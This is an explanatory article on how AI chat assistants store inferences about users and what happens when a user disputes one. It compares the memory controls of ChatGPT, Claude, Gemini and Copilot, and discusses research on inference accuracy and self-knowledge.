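# When a user rejects what an AI assistant remembers about them: keeping, flagging or erasing the inference

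## How chat assistants form and store beliefs about their users

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which produce text by continuing the text they receive. On its own, a model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so companies have added long-term memory, software that writes and stores text about each user and gives it to the model in later conversations. Some of that text repeats what the user said, and some of it consists of conclusions the user never stated. Users can often read part of what is stored, and sometimes they say that a conclusion is wrong. The designer's options then depend on how the system reached the conclusion and where it is stored.

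### Weights, prompts and stored text

The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts the memory of these systems into three kinds. Parametric memory is knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Working memory is the context window, the text the model can process at one time. External memory is storage outside the model from which software can fetch text.

A model's weights do not change during a conversation. ChatGPT can recall a user's home town because software puts a sentence about it into the context window along with the user's new message. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, shows that ChatGPT at the time received a numbered list of dated sentences about the user among its instructions, before the user's first word. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may also use chats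 and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves a setting switched on, but ChatGPT does not rely on that training to recall the home town.

Developers could in principle store personal memory in a model's weights instead. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on set of weights for each of eight users in a benchmark. Without any stored text, these models correctly answered 59.9% of questions about the users, compared with 47.8% for a system that retrieved text. They were also more likely than the retrieval system to invent answers about things the user had never mentioned. *Route to Remember* reports that production systems still build memory almost entirely from text. This makes disputed conclusions easier to correct, because a developer can find and change a sentence in a database, while a conclusion spread through weights has no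 single entry to delete.

### How an inference gets into memory

Dana, an invented user, asks an assistant over several weeks to tighten her CV, then to help word a resignation letter, then to compare salaries in her field. She never says why. By the end of the month, the assistant has stored the sentence "wants to leave her job".

To infer that Dana "wants to leave her job", the system starts by extracting information from her messages. A language model goes through each conversation and pulls out short statements, such as that the user asked for edits to a CV, asked for help with a resignation letter, or asked about salaries. Anyone with the chat log could check these. The system then merges or interprets the statements. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives a harmless example. A user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system condenses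 the corrections into one statement that the user prefers the day first. The inference about Dana is made in the same way, but with much more room for error. Du describes current methods for this step as fragile and hard to validate.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) treats extraction and interpretation as separate steps. Extraction takes explicit facts out of messages, and interpretation then uses general knowledge to derive something further about the person. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet a model can plausibly guess at all of them from what it has learned about workplaces. An inference, in this sense, is a conclusion about the user that goes beyond what the user said. If a user asks for help with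 a resignation letter, the request is a remembered fact, but "wants to leave her job" is an inference, because it assumes that people who ask for resignation letters are asking for themselves.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, grade claims about a user on four levels. A grounded claim restates what the user said, and a reasonable one adds a single common-sense step. A stereotype claim relies on what people in the user's job or group are supposedly like, and a fabricated claim has no basis in the evidence. For each of twelve models, between 35% and 49% of the claims in personalised answers were stereotypes or fabrications. Dana's entry probably counts as reasonable, but if the assistant had added that she was fed up with her manager, that would be fabrication. The grades depend only on the evidence the assistant had, not on whether the claim is true.

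People often call such stored conclusions the assistant's beliefs. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, defines a belief as the assistant's best understanding of one attribute of the user, such as health or location, given the dialogue so far. The user's current state consists of a value for each attribute. The assistant cannot observe that state directly, but each message supplies evidence about some part of it. This definition treats the stored sentence as an estimate that later messages can overturn, and it does not imply that the assistant has an inner life.

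The system saves an inference as a memory entry, a piece of text about the user that software can give to the model in later conversations. This step tends to hide the difference between a fact and a guess. "Wants to leave her job" and "lives in Leeds" look alike in a list, even if Dana said only the second. The ChatGPT profile that Embrace The Red published included a confidence level for each line, but the level was always "high". Provenance, a record of which messages or entries an inference came from, would preserve the difference. Monteiro and colleagues built such a record into their research tool, so users can trace each inference back to the extracted facts and then to the original messages.

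An assistant can also store a conclusion about a user from one passing remark rather than weeks of requests. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models an ordinary task, such as organising a garage, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote their own memory notes. Three of them recorded the remark in every episode, a fourth in 99% and the fifth in 78%. When the user didn't make the remark, the models wrote such a note in at most 5% of episodes. One model turned the remark into a general trait, writing that the user "gets anxious easily", and added an instruction to use gentle, reassuring language.

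The last steps are retrieval and use. Suppose Dana later asks whether to join a two-year training scheme that her employer pays for. The software searches for relevant stored text, finds the entry and adds it to the prompt. The assistant then warns her that she may have to repay the fees if she leaves early. Dana has not mentioned leaving in this conversation, and the reply may not show where the idea came from.

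*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes a harmless case. Willison, a software developer, asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume and got back a picture with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a place that had come up in earlier chats. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cross-domain leakage" for more serious cases, where a memory from one part of a person's life affects answers about another.

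Models readily write inferences about their users into memory, but how much these stored inferences change answers in general is less certain. In Cahyono's test, four of the five models left critical information out of later, unrelated answers more often when their own notes about the anxious user were in memory, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But some of that increase came from having any notes on an earlier chat. When the comparison was with notes from the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear for only one model, at 8 points.

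### Three forms of storage

Deployed assistants hold text about their users in three forms, and an unstated conclusion sits somewhere different in each.

The oldest form of memory in ChatGPT is a list of entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, traces it to April 2024, when ChatGPT began to write short "saved memories" during conversations. Since August 2026, Claude has used a related method, adding to a set of short topic files as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The inference about Dana is a separate entry in a list like ChatGPT's, or a sentence in a file about her work. She can find it there, and a developer can attach a date, a source or a warning to it.

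A memory summary is a description of the user that the assistant writes and rewrites from past conversations. ChatGPT's newer memory takes this form. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming reviews many conversations and updates what ChatGPT remembers. For example, a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, updates its summary every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

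A summary may include the inference only as part of a longer description, in a phrase like "preparing for a career change", and the next rewrite may reword, strengthen or drop it. The profile that Willison extracted from ChatGPT in 2025 had passages like this. One described an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans, and cited as evidence a mixture of questions about migration, pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. Users may also see less than the system holds. ChatGPT currently shows them a high-level view of its memory, which OpenAI warns may omit details. Dana could read her summary, find nothing about her job, and still get answers based on the assumption that she is leaving it.

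An assistant can search past chats without storing any conclusions about the user. Willison examined an earlier version of Claude's memory that worked only this way. Two tools fetched text from old conversations, and Claude kept no profile of the user. Under that design, "wants to leave her job" is not stored anywhere. When Dana asks about the training scheme, the search retrieves the chat about the resignation letter, and the model draws the conclusion while composing its answer. It may draw the same conclusion again next week, and there is no entry to correct, only the old chats.

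Current products mix these forms. Claude keeps topic files and, for paying users, searches past chats. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories and past chats, and for some users on files and connected apps such as Gmail. An assistant can therefore store an inference about Dana in an entry, reword it in a summary and make it again from a search.

### What 2,050 real entries contain

Companies do not publish what their assistants store about people, so outside evidence is thin. The most detailed comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's saved memories. The researchers had access to these entries because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) recruited ChatGPT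 users on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, guided them through requesting their data and had them donate the files. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used 80 of these donors, mostly from the United States and Europe, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. All the entries came from 65 of them, and the researchers could trace each entry to the message that had triggered it.

Users had asked for very few of these entries. Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unprompted, though a keyword search will miss requests in other words and perhaps in other languages, since 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in a language other than English. In a larger study, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had a language model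 label 12,112 entries from 766 donors as a first pass, and found signs of a request in only 0.6%. These figures do not show how many entries were guesses, because an unrequested entry can record exactly what a user said.

Of the 2,050 entries, 52% had psychological content, meaning that they described the user's desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs or other mental states. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the entries, and on a sample it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. Much of this material is less intimate than it may sound, because desires appear in 73% of the psychological entries and include ordinary preferences and goals. Dana's entry would count as a desire. But the psychological entries also include one about a user's fear of failure over major career decisions. By a separate and less reliable labelling, 28% of all entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines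 it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, most often health.

Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the entries as directly grounded in what the user had written, but this is weaker evidence against fabrication than it seems. The figure measures word overlap, the share of an entry's words that also occur in the comparison text. It reaches 84% only when that text includes earlier memories as well as conversations, so an entry can score well by repeating an older one. The overlap is 63% when entries are compared only with the user's messages in the same conversation.

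In a second test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's full history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries were rated too low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o did not see. Even so, roughly a fifth of the entries went beyond the user's own words. One weakly supported entry, "User likes Nirvana", was about a user who had asked for bands like Nirvana.

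An entry can also match a conversation and still be false of the person. The researchers compared stored text with typed text but did not check either against the donors' lives. People paste in other people's documents, write fiction, ask on behalf of friends, and look into things they will never do. If Dana wanted the resignation letter for her brother, "asked for help with a resignation letter" would still match the chat log, and "wants to leave her job" would be a reasonable but false inference from it.

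### Keep, flag or erase

Dana opens her memory settings, sees "wants to leave her job" and tells the assistant that this is wrong. This is a denial, an explicit statement by a user that an inference about them is wrong or that the assistant should not hold it. Dana may know something that the chat log does not show, such as that a letter she discussed was someone else's. Or she may have been planning to leave and not want the assistant to keep a record of it.

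The designer of the memory system can respond in three ways. The first is to keep the inference stored and in use after the denial. The next time Dana asks about the training scheme, the assistant will again assume that she is leaving. If the letter was for her brother, she will keep getting advice based on his situation.

Flagging the inference means keeping it on record, marking it as disputed or withdrawn, and restricting its use. The entry might read "wants to leave her job (inferred from three requests; user says this is wrong)", and the assistant would stop basing career advice on it. To restrict its use, the software could withhold the entry from the model altogether or supply it only with Dana's objection.

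Erasing the inference means removing it and its copies from everything the assistant can draw on. If Dana was in fact about to resign, the assistant loses correct and useful context. Deleting one line may not be enough, because the memory summary may also describe her as preparing for a career change. Even after every copy is gone, her chat history still contains the CV, the resignation letter and the salary question that the system based the inference on.

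## What deployed assistants do when a user rejects a remembered inference

The effect of Dana's objection depends on the product and on where she makes it. ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all let users correct or delete remembered information, but most of the controls change one copy of an inference and leave the chats the system drew it from. The companies also tend to write their deletion instructions for things the user has said, so the instructions are awkward to follow for a conclusion the user never typed.

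### ChatGPT

ChatGPT has two versions of memory, which OpenAI's help page (updated October 2026) calls "improved memory" and "legacy saved memories". Some users can switch between them. In the legacy version, a user can delete a line about her job from the list of saved memories, while in the improved version she has to look for it in the memory summary.

OpenAI says the summary can omit a detail that ChatGPT still uses when the detail is less relevant, is unsuitable for a summary, or comes from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. An inference from three separate chats could plausibly be omitted for the last reason. Dana can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her, but the answer is generated too and may be just as incomplete.

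Dana may learn more from an answer that uses the inference. When ChatGPT warns her about repaying the training fees, a "Sources" link may appear below the reply, listing a past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. This is the closest ChatGPT comes to showing where an inference came from. If the list includes the chat about the resignation letter, she can open that chat, delete it or mark it as not relevant.

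OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor behind a response. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a reporter who asked for a portrait based on what ChatGPT remembered and got one with a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married. The ring would be hard to trace because it could have come from a stored entry, an old chat, or the model's default depiction of adults. Each of these would need a different correction.

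If Dana finds the phrase in her summary, she can highlight it and type a correction, or tell ChatGPT in an ordinary chat that it is wrong. OpenAI does not explain whether the system then stores her correction so that it doesn't draw the same conclusion again.

She may also see the option "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says it reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. That would suit a user who finds a true memory painful or embarrassing better than it suits Dana, who objects that the inference is false. ChatGPT could in principle stop mentioning her resignation but still give career advice that assumes it, and she would have trouble noticing.

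Deletion takes more work because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. A memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove information completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. They must also remove it from everywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files in ChatGPT's Library and connected apps.

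Dana never shared the information, so she can't delete the chat where she first shared it. She would have to work out that the inference came from three requests, then delete the chats containing the CV edits, the resignation letter and the salary comparison. All three chats are accurate, and she may still need them. If she had connected Gmail and emailed the letter to her brother, she would have to deal with that copy too. Even then, the changes can take time to reach every part of the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

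The broader memory controls don't delete the chats either. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows and stops ChatGPT from using memory. If Dana later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats, and one of those memories could be the inference she rejected. On accounts with a "Reference chat history" setting, turning it off schedules everything ChatGPT has remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

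### The June 2026 revision and its scores

OpenAI introduced the improved version in June 2026, partly because saved memories went out of date. The company also said that saved memories could contradict one another, in a post quoted by the technology news site Thurrott. A disputed inference can easily produce such a contradiction. If ChatGPT records Dana's denial as a new entry and leaves the old one, the list will hold both "wants to leave her job" and "is happy in her job". A background process that rewrites the whole memory might reconcile them.

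Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's test scores for three abilities. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, preference adherence from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%.

OpenAI's announcement explains what each score measures. The recall test uses prompts that depend on a fact about the user, such as which underwater camera they own, and rewards answers that use the fact correctly. Preference adherence measures whether answers respect what the user wants, such as when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones. The test of accuracy over time uses prompts whose right answer changes as time passes. For example, a user who has come home from Singapore should get takeaway suggestions near home.

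None of the three tests, as OpenAI describes them, checks whether a rejected inference stays out of later answers. The recall test rewards the use of true facts, and OpenAI does not mention a penalty for acting on false guesses. The preference adherence test comes closest, because OpenAI lists "don't bring up Stan again" as one kind of preference. If the test included instructions like that, some of the remaining 28.7% could be cases where ChatGPT brought up something the user had asked it to drop, but OpenAI does not break the figure down.

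Some users found the new version harder to correct. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user named Deltarune objected that the summary interprets past chats and gives users less control over individual memories. Another user had relied on finding and fixing individual wrong entries, and could no longer tell known facts from ChatGPT's inferences. A staff member replied that OpenAI did not intend the summary to replace saved memories, and passed the complaints on. These few posts don't show how common the problem is.

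### Claude

Claude's current memory still lets users correct one item at a time. According to Anthropic's help page as of the end of August 2026, the memory settings list everything Claude remembers by topic. Dana can open the topic about her work, read the sentence about leaving her job, and edit or delete it. She can also tell Claude in a chat to change or forget it, and the update applies from her next conversation. An unstated inference should be easier to find here than in ChatGPT's summary, because Dana reads the stored text itself.

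Deleting the chat about the resignation letter would not help her, because Claude keeps the memory entries that came from a conversation even after the user deletes it. Claude's older memory does drop deleted conversations from its summary, so a user who got used to deleting chats there would leave the inference in place in the newer version.

If Dana deletes the entry but keeps the chats, Claude can still search them if she has a paid plan and hasn't turned off a separate search setting. She could also pause memory, which stops Claude from using its stored memories or adding to them but doesn't delete any. Resetting memory would remove the inference, but it would also permanently delete everything else in memory, including the separate memories Claude keeps for each project.

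Anthropic prevents some disputes by limiting what Claude stores. Claude does not save topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user opts in. A notice then appears each time it saves one, so the user can object immediately. Claude never saves criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Dana's career plans are in neither group, so she would have to find the entry herself.

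### Gemini

Until November 2026, Gemini users could inspect little of what the assistant remembered about them. The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* reports that some had complained on Google's developer forum that they could not edit or delete individual memories. Google then began to offer a page called Memory summary. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*), but Android Authority, which published Keverenge's article, also found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country.

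Gemini's memory page shows a bulleted list grouped into categories, including the user's career. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that users can rewrite or delete any line, or type an instruction and let Gemini make the change. The page at least sometimes includes inferences the user never stated. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that it mixed up the reviewer's real interests with experiments the reviewer had run in Gemini. When a correction is unclear, Gemini asks a follow-up question before changing anything. That could help Dana, since "this is wrong" doesn't tell Gemini that the letter was for her brother.

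In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). According to Android Authority, Google warned that Gemini might conclude that someone loves golf when they are only a supportive parent, and advised users to correct such mistakes. In Dana's case, too, the evidence is real but concerns someone close to her.

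If Dana deletes the line, the original chat remains, and Gemini keeps a record of the deletion and when it happened in its history of memory changes. It is unclear whether Gemini ever uses this history to stop a deleted conclusion from returning. Turning memory off would stop Gemini from adding new facts but would not delete what it has already learned, including the line.

Google's March 2026 instructions for completely removing information that came from connected apps predate the summary page. They tell users to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app that holds it, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in whichever place remained. The instructions work for a flight booking in Gmail but are harder to apply to the inference about Dana, which no single chat or email contains.

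### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft has separate consumer and workplace versions of Copilot, and they treat inferences differently. In the consumer version, users find out what Copilot has stored by asking, "What do you know about me?" On its privacy page, as of August 2026, Microsoft tells users to remove an item by asking Copilot to forget it, and then to repeat the first question as a check. This check is weak because if the second answer omits the item, Copilot may have deleted it or may just have written a shorter summary.

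Deleting all of consumer Copilot's memory does not delete the conversation history, which Microsoft keeps for 18 months unless the user deletes it. Microsoft advises users to delete any conversation they do not want Copilot to use for personalisation. Copilot can also draw on activity in Bing, MSN and the Edge browser if a separate setting is on. It could therefore reach the same conclusion from Dana's searches for job vacancies on her brother's behalf, even after she has cleared her chats.

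Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, stores two kinds of memory. The first is a list of saved memories, which can include things Copilot has inferred. Users can delete these one at a time, according to an October 2026 version of Microsoft's help page. The second is details that Copilot infers from the user's chat history. According to Microsoft's February 2026 instructions, users who want to delete these should either switch off personalisation from chat history, which removes all of them at once, or contact their IT administrator. If the user switches the setting back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted inferences.

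A third Microsoft page, written for administrators and current in May 2026, mentions a narrower method. If a user deletes every chat in which they shared or referred to a piece of information, its traces disappear from the chat-history details within seven days. As with ChatGPT, Dana would have to guess which chats those were.

Dana may have a more urgent reason to try. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps its memories in a hidden folder of the user's work mailbox, and the employer's administrators can search both the saved and the inferred ones. Someone at her company could find "wants to leave her job", though she never wrote it. Asking an administrator to delete it would draw attention to it. The audit log also doesn't record changes to memory, so it would contain no evidence that she had removed or corrected the inference.

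### Which controls keep, flag or erase

Few of these controls erase an inference completely on their own. In the table, "erase in part" means that a control removes one copy but leaves another, or leaves the chats from which the assistant could draw the same inference again.

| Assistant | What the user does | What happens to the inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Corrects the summary, or objects in a chat | The remembered text should change; the old chats stay | Erase in part |
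| ChatGPT | Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to it less; every source stays | Closest to flag |
| ChatGPT | Deletes only the saved memory | The chats stay | Erase in part |
| ChatGPT | Deletes only the chat | A separate saved memory may stay | Keep, if there is a saved memory |
| ChatGPT | Removes it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and apps | ChatGPT has nothing left to draw on; logs may last 30 days | Erase |
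| Claude | Edits or deletes the topic, or tells Claude to forget | The entry changes or goes; the chats stay | Erase in part |
| Claude | Deletes only the chat | The memory entry stays | Keep |
| Claude | Pauses memory | All memories stay in storage, out of use | Closest to flag |
| Claude | Resets memory | All memories go; the chats stay | Erase in part |
| Gemini | Rewrites or deletes a line in the summary | The chat and a history of the change stay | Erase in part |
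| Gemini | Turns memory off | Gemini learns nothing new; old memories stay | Keep in storage |
| Copilot (consumer) | Tells Copilot to forget it | The item goes; the conversations stay | Erase in part |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Deletes a saved memory | Inferences from chat history may stay | Erase in part |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Turns off personalisation from chat history | All inferences from chats go, but return if the user reverses this within 30 days | Erase in part |

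No control in the table marks an inference as disputed. "Don't mention this again" restricts how ChatGPT uses a piece of information, but it works the same way whether the information is false or true but unwelcome. Pausing Claude's memory stops Claude from using any entry, including those Dana agrees with.

### Age prediction

When a user rejects an ordinary memory, the companies accept the user's word, even if the deletion is incomplete. OpenAI does not accept the user's word alone when ChatGPT predicts that they are under 18. It began introducing age prediction on consumer accounts in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in November 2026, the system considers the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how old the account is. An adult who often helps a child with homework might well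 produce some of the same signals as a teenager.

OpenAI may use its age prediction to treat an account as a teenager's even if the owner gave an adult date of birth when signing up. A new prediction can also move someone to the teen version after months on the adult one. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that the company defaults to the safer experience when unsure of someone's age. ChatGPT then limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and some other material. The account otherwise keeps working, and OpenAI notifies the user by email and in ChatGPT.

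The account settings show which age category ChatGPT has assigned, but users cannot edit their date of birth there. To reverse a wrong prediction, an adult must verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. The document must show the user's full name, date of birth and photograph, but the user may cover the identity number. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the restrictions.

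Persona, which checks users' ages for OpenAI, deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes neither to OpenAI. It sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction, which suggests that a selfie check can replace one estimate with another. An adult who looks young may therefore need to submit a document. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users resented having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age.

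OpenAI says that adults moved into the teen version by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, but the option may be missing for other accounts. In November 2026, a fault in the mobile apps showed the option to some ineligible users. Users can object by email to OpenAI's use of their data for age prediction.

Once an adult verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the system cannot mistake them for a minor again. The company makes no such promise about ordinary inferences that users correct in ChatGPT's memory.

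### Safety notes that ignore the memory settings

ChatGPT can also use information about earlier conversations after a user has turned memory off. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes about earlier signs of danger that might matter in a later conversation. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may later use similar methods for biology and cyber security.

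OpenAI states that it keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not use them for general personalisation. Users cannot disable the notes by turning off memory or by opening a temporary chat, where ChatGPT creates no memories. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may still use limited information from earlier conversations in temporary chats for safety and security.

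ChatGPT's notes about possible danger can be based on a misunderstanding of what the user meant, although OpenAI calls them factual. If a novelist asks about poisons for a plot and denies any wish to hurt someone, ChatGPT might still carry a note about the request into a later chat. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality and 4.93 for relevance to safety. Some notes may therefore contain errors, but the factuality average does not show how many were wrong or how badly.

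In OpenAI's internal tests on difficult cases that ran across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved with the notes by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. People in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the notes. OpenAI gives no figure for how long it keeps the notes, and it describes no way for a user to read a note or dispute its contents.

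## What a denial means and how much it proves

When a user says "that's wrong about me", the designer knows that the user objects to an inference, but not why. If Dana is about to resign and only wants privacy, an assistant that replaced "wants to leave her job" with "is happy in her job" would store something false. The designer has to work out what Dana means, and then how much weight to give her denial against the three requests in her chat history.

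### What "that's wrong" can mean

In the simplest case, the inference is false. Dana was helping her brother and has no wish to leave.

The inference may also have been true when the assistant made it. Suppose Dana wanted to leave in March, then got a new manager in April and changed her mind. Her denial is correct about the present, although the assistant read the March conversations accurately.

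Or the inference may have been true only on one occasion. Dana drafted the letter after a bad meeting and felt better the next morning, so "Wants to leave her job" records how she felt that evening as a lasting fact about her.

Some users object to a true inference because they don't want the assistant to keep it. Dana may have accepted another job and want no record of it, particularly on a work account whose memories her employer's administrators can search. She might naturally say "That's wrong" because it is shorter than an explanation and reveals nothing.

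Dana may also not be ready to admit, even to herself, that the inference is true. People can spend weeks preparing to leave a job while telling themselves that they are only looking. Such a denial is sincere, so its tone won't distinguish it from a correct one.

Finally, she may deny the inference because of how it makes her look. A colleague may be looking at her screen, or she may dislike seeming disloyal, even when only software is processing her reply.

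If the inference is false, out of date or true of only one evening, the stored sentence needs correcting. If it is true but unwelcome, Dana wants the assistant to stop using it, and changing it would only make the record less accurate. A denial can also have more than one meaning, as when a user whom an assistant wrongly believes to be pregnant objects both to the error and to having the subject in memory at all.

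### Asking without pressing for a confession

The assistant could simply ask Dana which she means. But if it asks "Is this untrue, or would you rather I didn't know?", the second answer admits that she is leaving, and so, more or less, does a refusal to answer. It is safer to ask what she wants done:

"I'll stop using that for now. Would you like to correct it, mark it as out of date, or have me leave the subject alone? You don't need to give a reason."

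If the letter was for her brother, Dana can correct the entry and say so. If she changed her mind, or was only angry that evening, she can mark it as out of date. Anyone can ask the assistant to leave the subject alone, including someone who thinks the inference is false but doesn't want to explain, so that choice doesn't show whether the inference is true. Because of the opening promise, Dana doesn't have to win an argument before the assistant stops giving her advice about resigning.

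This question cannot distinguish a false inference from a true one that Dana isn't ready to admit. The assistant shouldn't try to find out which it is, because the only way would be to press her.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro and colleagues asked about truth and acceptability separately. Participants rated the statement "This inference is accurate about me/my life" and how comfortable they were with the system having made the inference. The researchers could ask about accuracy directly because they collected the text of an inference only if the participant chose to share it. A commercial assistant doesn't offer this protection if it saves the user's answer in the same chat history it learns from.

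The question also works better if the assistant shows Dana the messages behind the inference. Participants in the study used the evidence panel to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up, and to decide what to correct or restrict. If Dana saw the three requests, she could point to the letter and explain whose it was.

### What 18 users made of 215 inferences

The same study gives some idea of how often a disputed inference might be true, although it measured discomfort rather than denial. Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, most of whom used language models every day. Each uploaded their ChatGPT history to the research tool, which analysed up to 100 recent conversations and typically produced more than 400 inferences per person.

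Participants browsed these for about 15 minutes, then picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. From the rest of each category, the tool added the inference it had scored as most sensitive. This gave twelve inferences per person, except for one participant who had only a single inference about relationships, and 215 in all. Participants rated each one from 1 to 5 on accuracy, comfort and four other qualities, and then discussed them in an interview.

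The 18 participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences (77.2%) as accurate and another 7% as neutral. Their average comfort rating was 4.0, and they reported more interest than distress. Still, 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Of the 215 inferences, 22 were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for the role, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. The tool attached the wrong name to another participant. For a third, it treated a single request as an ongoing pattern of behaviour.

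Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable. They tended to involve emotionally sensitive subjects, identity details that could expose someone to discrimination, or confidential work. One participant disliked an inference about legal records and gender identity because of the political climate, and another did not want anyone to learn what was new in their unpublished research.

Participants wanted to be able to correct inaccurate inferences. The one who had made a single request wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time". For accurate inferences, they wanted restrictions that would let the system keep the inference but not use it for certain purposes or share it with certain recipients. On average, participants rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and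 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for them. So a user who rejects an accurate inference may mainly be worried about who else will see it.

Participants were uncomfortable with 37 inferences that they had rated as clearly accurate or inaccurate, and they had rated 15 of those (41%) as accurate. If they had denied all 37, a designer who treated each denial as proof of error would have been wrong in those 15 cases.

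These ratings are only a proxy for denials, because participants didn't have to accept or reject the inferences. In ordinary use, people may tolerate an uncomfortable inference or correct a wrong one that doesn't bother them. The tool also chose half of the inferences for their sensitivity, which probably increased the number that were accurate and unwelcome. But only the participants judged accuracy, so a true inference that someone was not ready to admit would count as inaccurate, lowering that number.

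Participants were uncomfortable with 9% of the inferences they rated accurate and roughly two thirds of those they rated inaccurate, so discomfort was a fairly good sign of error. Accurate inferences still made up 41% of the uncomfortable ones because there were about five times as many accurate inferences as inaccurate ones.

### Preferences and identity

A designer should trust a denial more when the user is in a position to know whether the inference is true. Philosophers have several explanations for the special standing of a person's statements about their own mind, which they call first-person authority.

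On the traditional view, which Descartes held, people have privileged access to their own thoughts. Dana can tell by introspection what she wants, while everyone else has to work it out from what she does. Other philosophers emphasise that she needs no evidence at all. She doesn't reread her CV to find out whether she wants to leave. On a third view, when Dana says she is staying, she may be making up her mind as well as describing it, and other people defer to her because the decision is hers.

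All of these accounts support trusting Dana about her present wants and intentions, and the same reasoning applies to preferences such as liking short answers. For some matters of identity, such as religion or gender, there may be no outside fact that could prove the person's own description wrong. But none of the accounts makes Dana an authority on what caused her behaviour or how often she interrupts people.

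The best-known challenge to self-knowledge in psychology is about whether people know what causes their behavior. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct introspective access to the higher-order mental processes that lead from a stimulus to a response. Subjects were sometimes unaware that something had influenced them, or that they had responded at all. If this is right, Dana could be mistaken about why she asked for a salary comparison and still be right that she doesn't want to leave.

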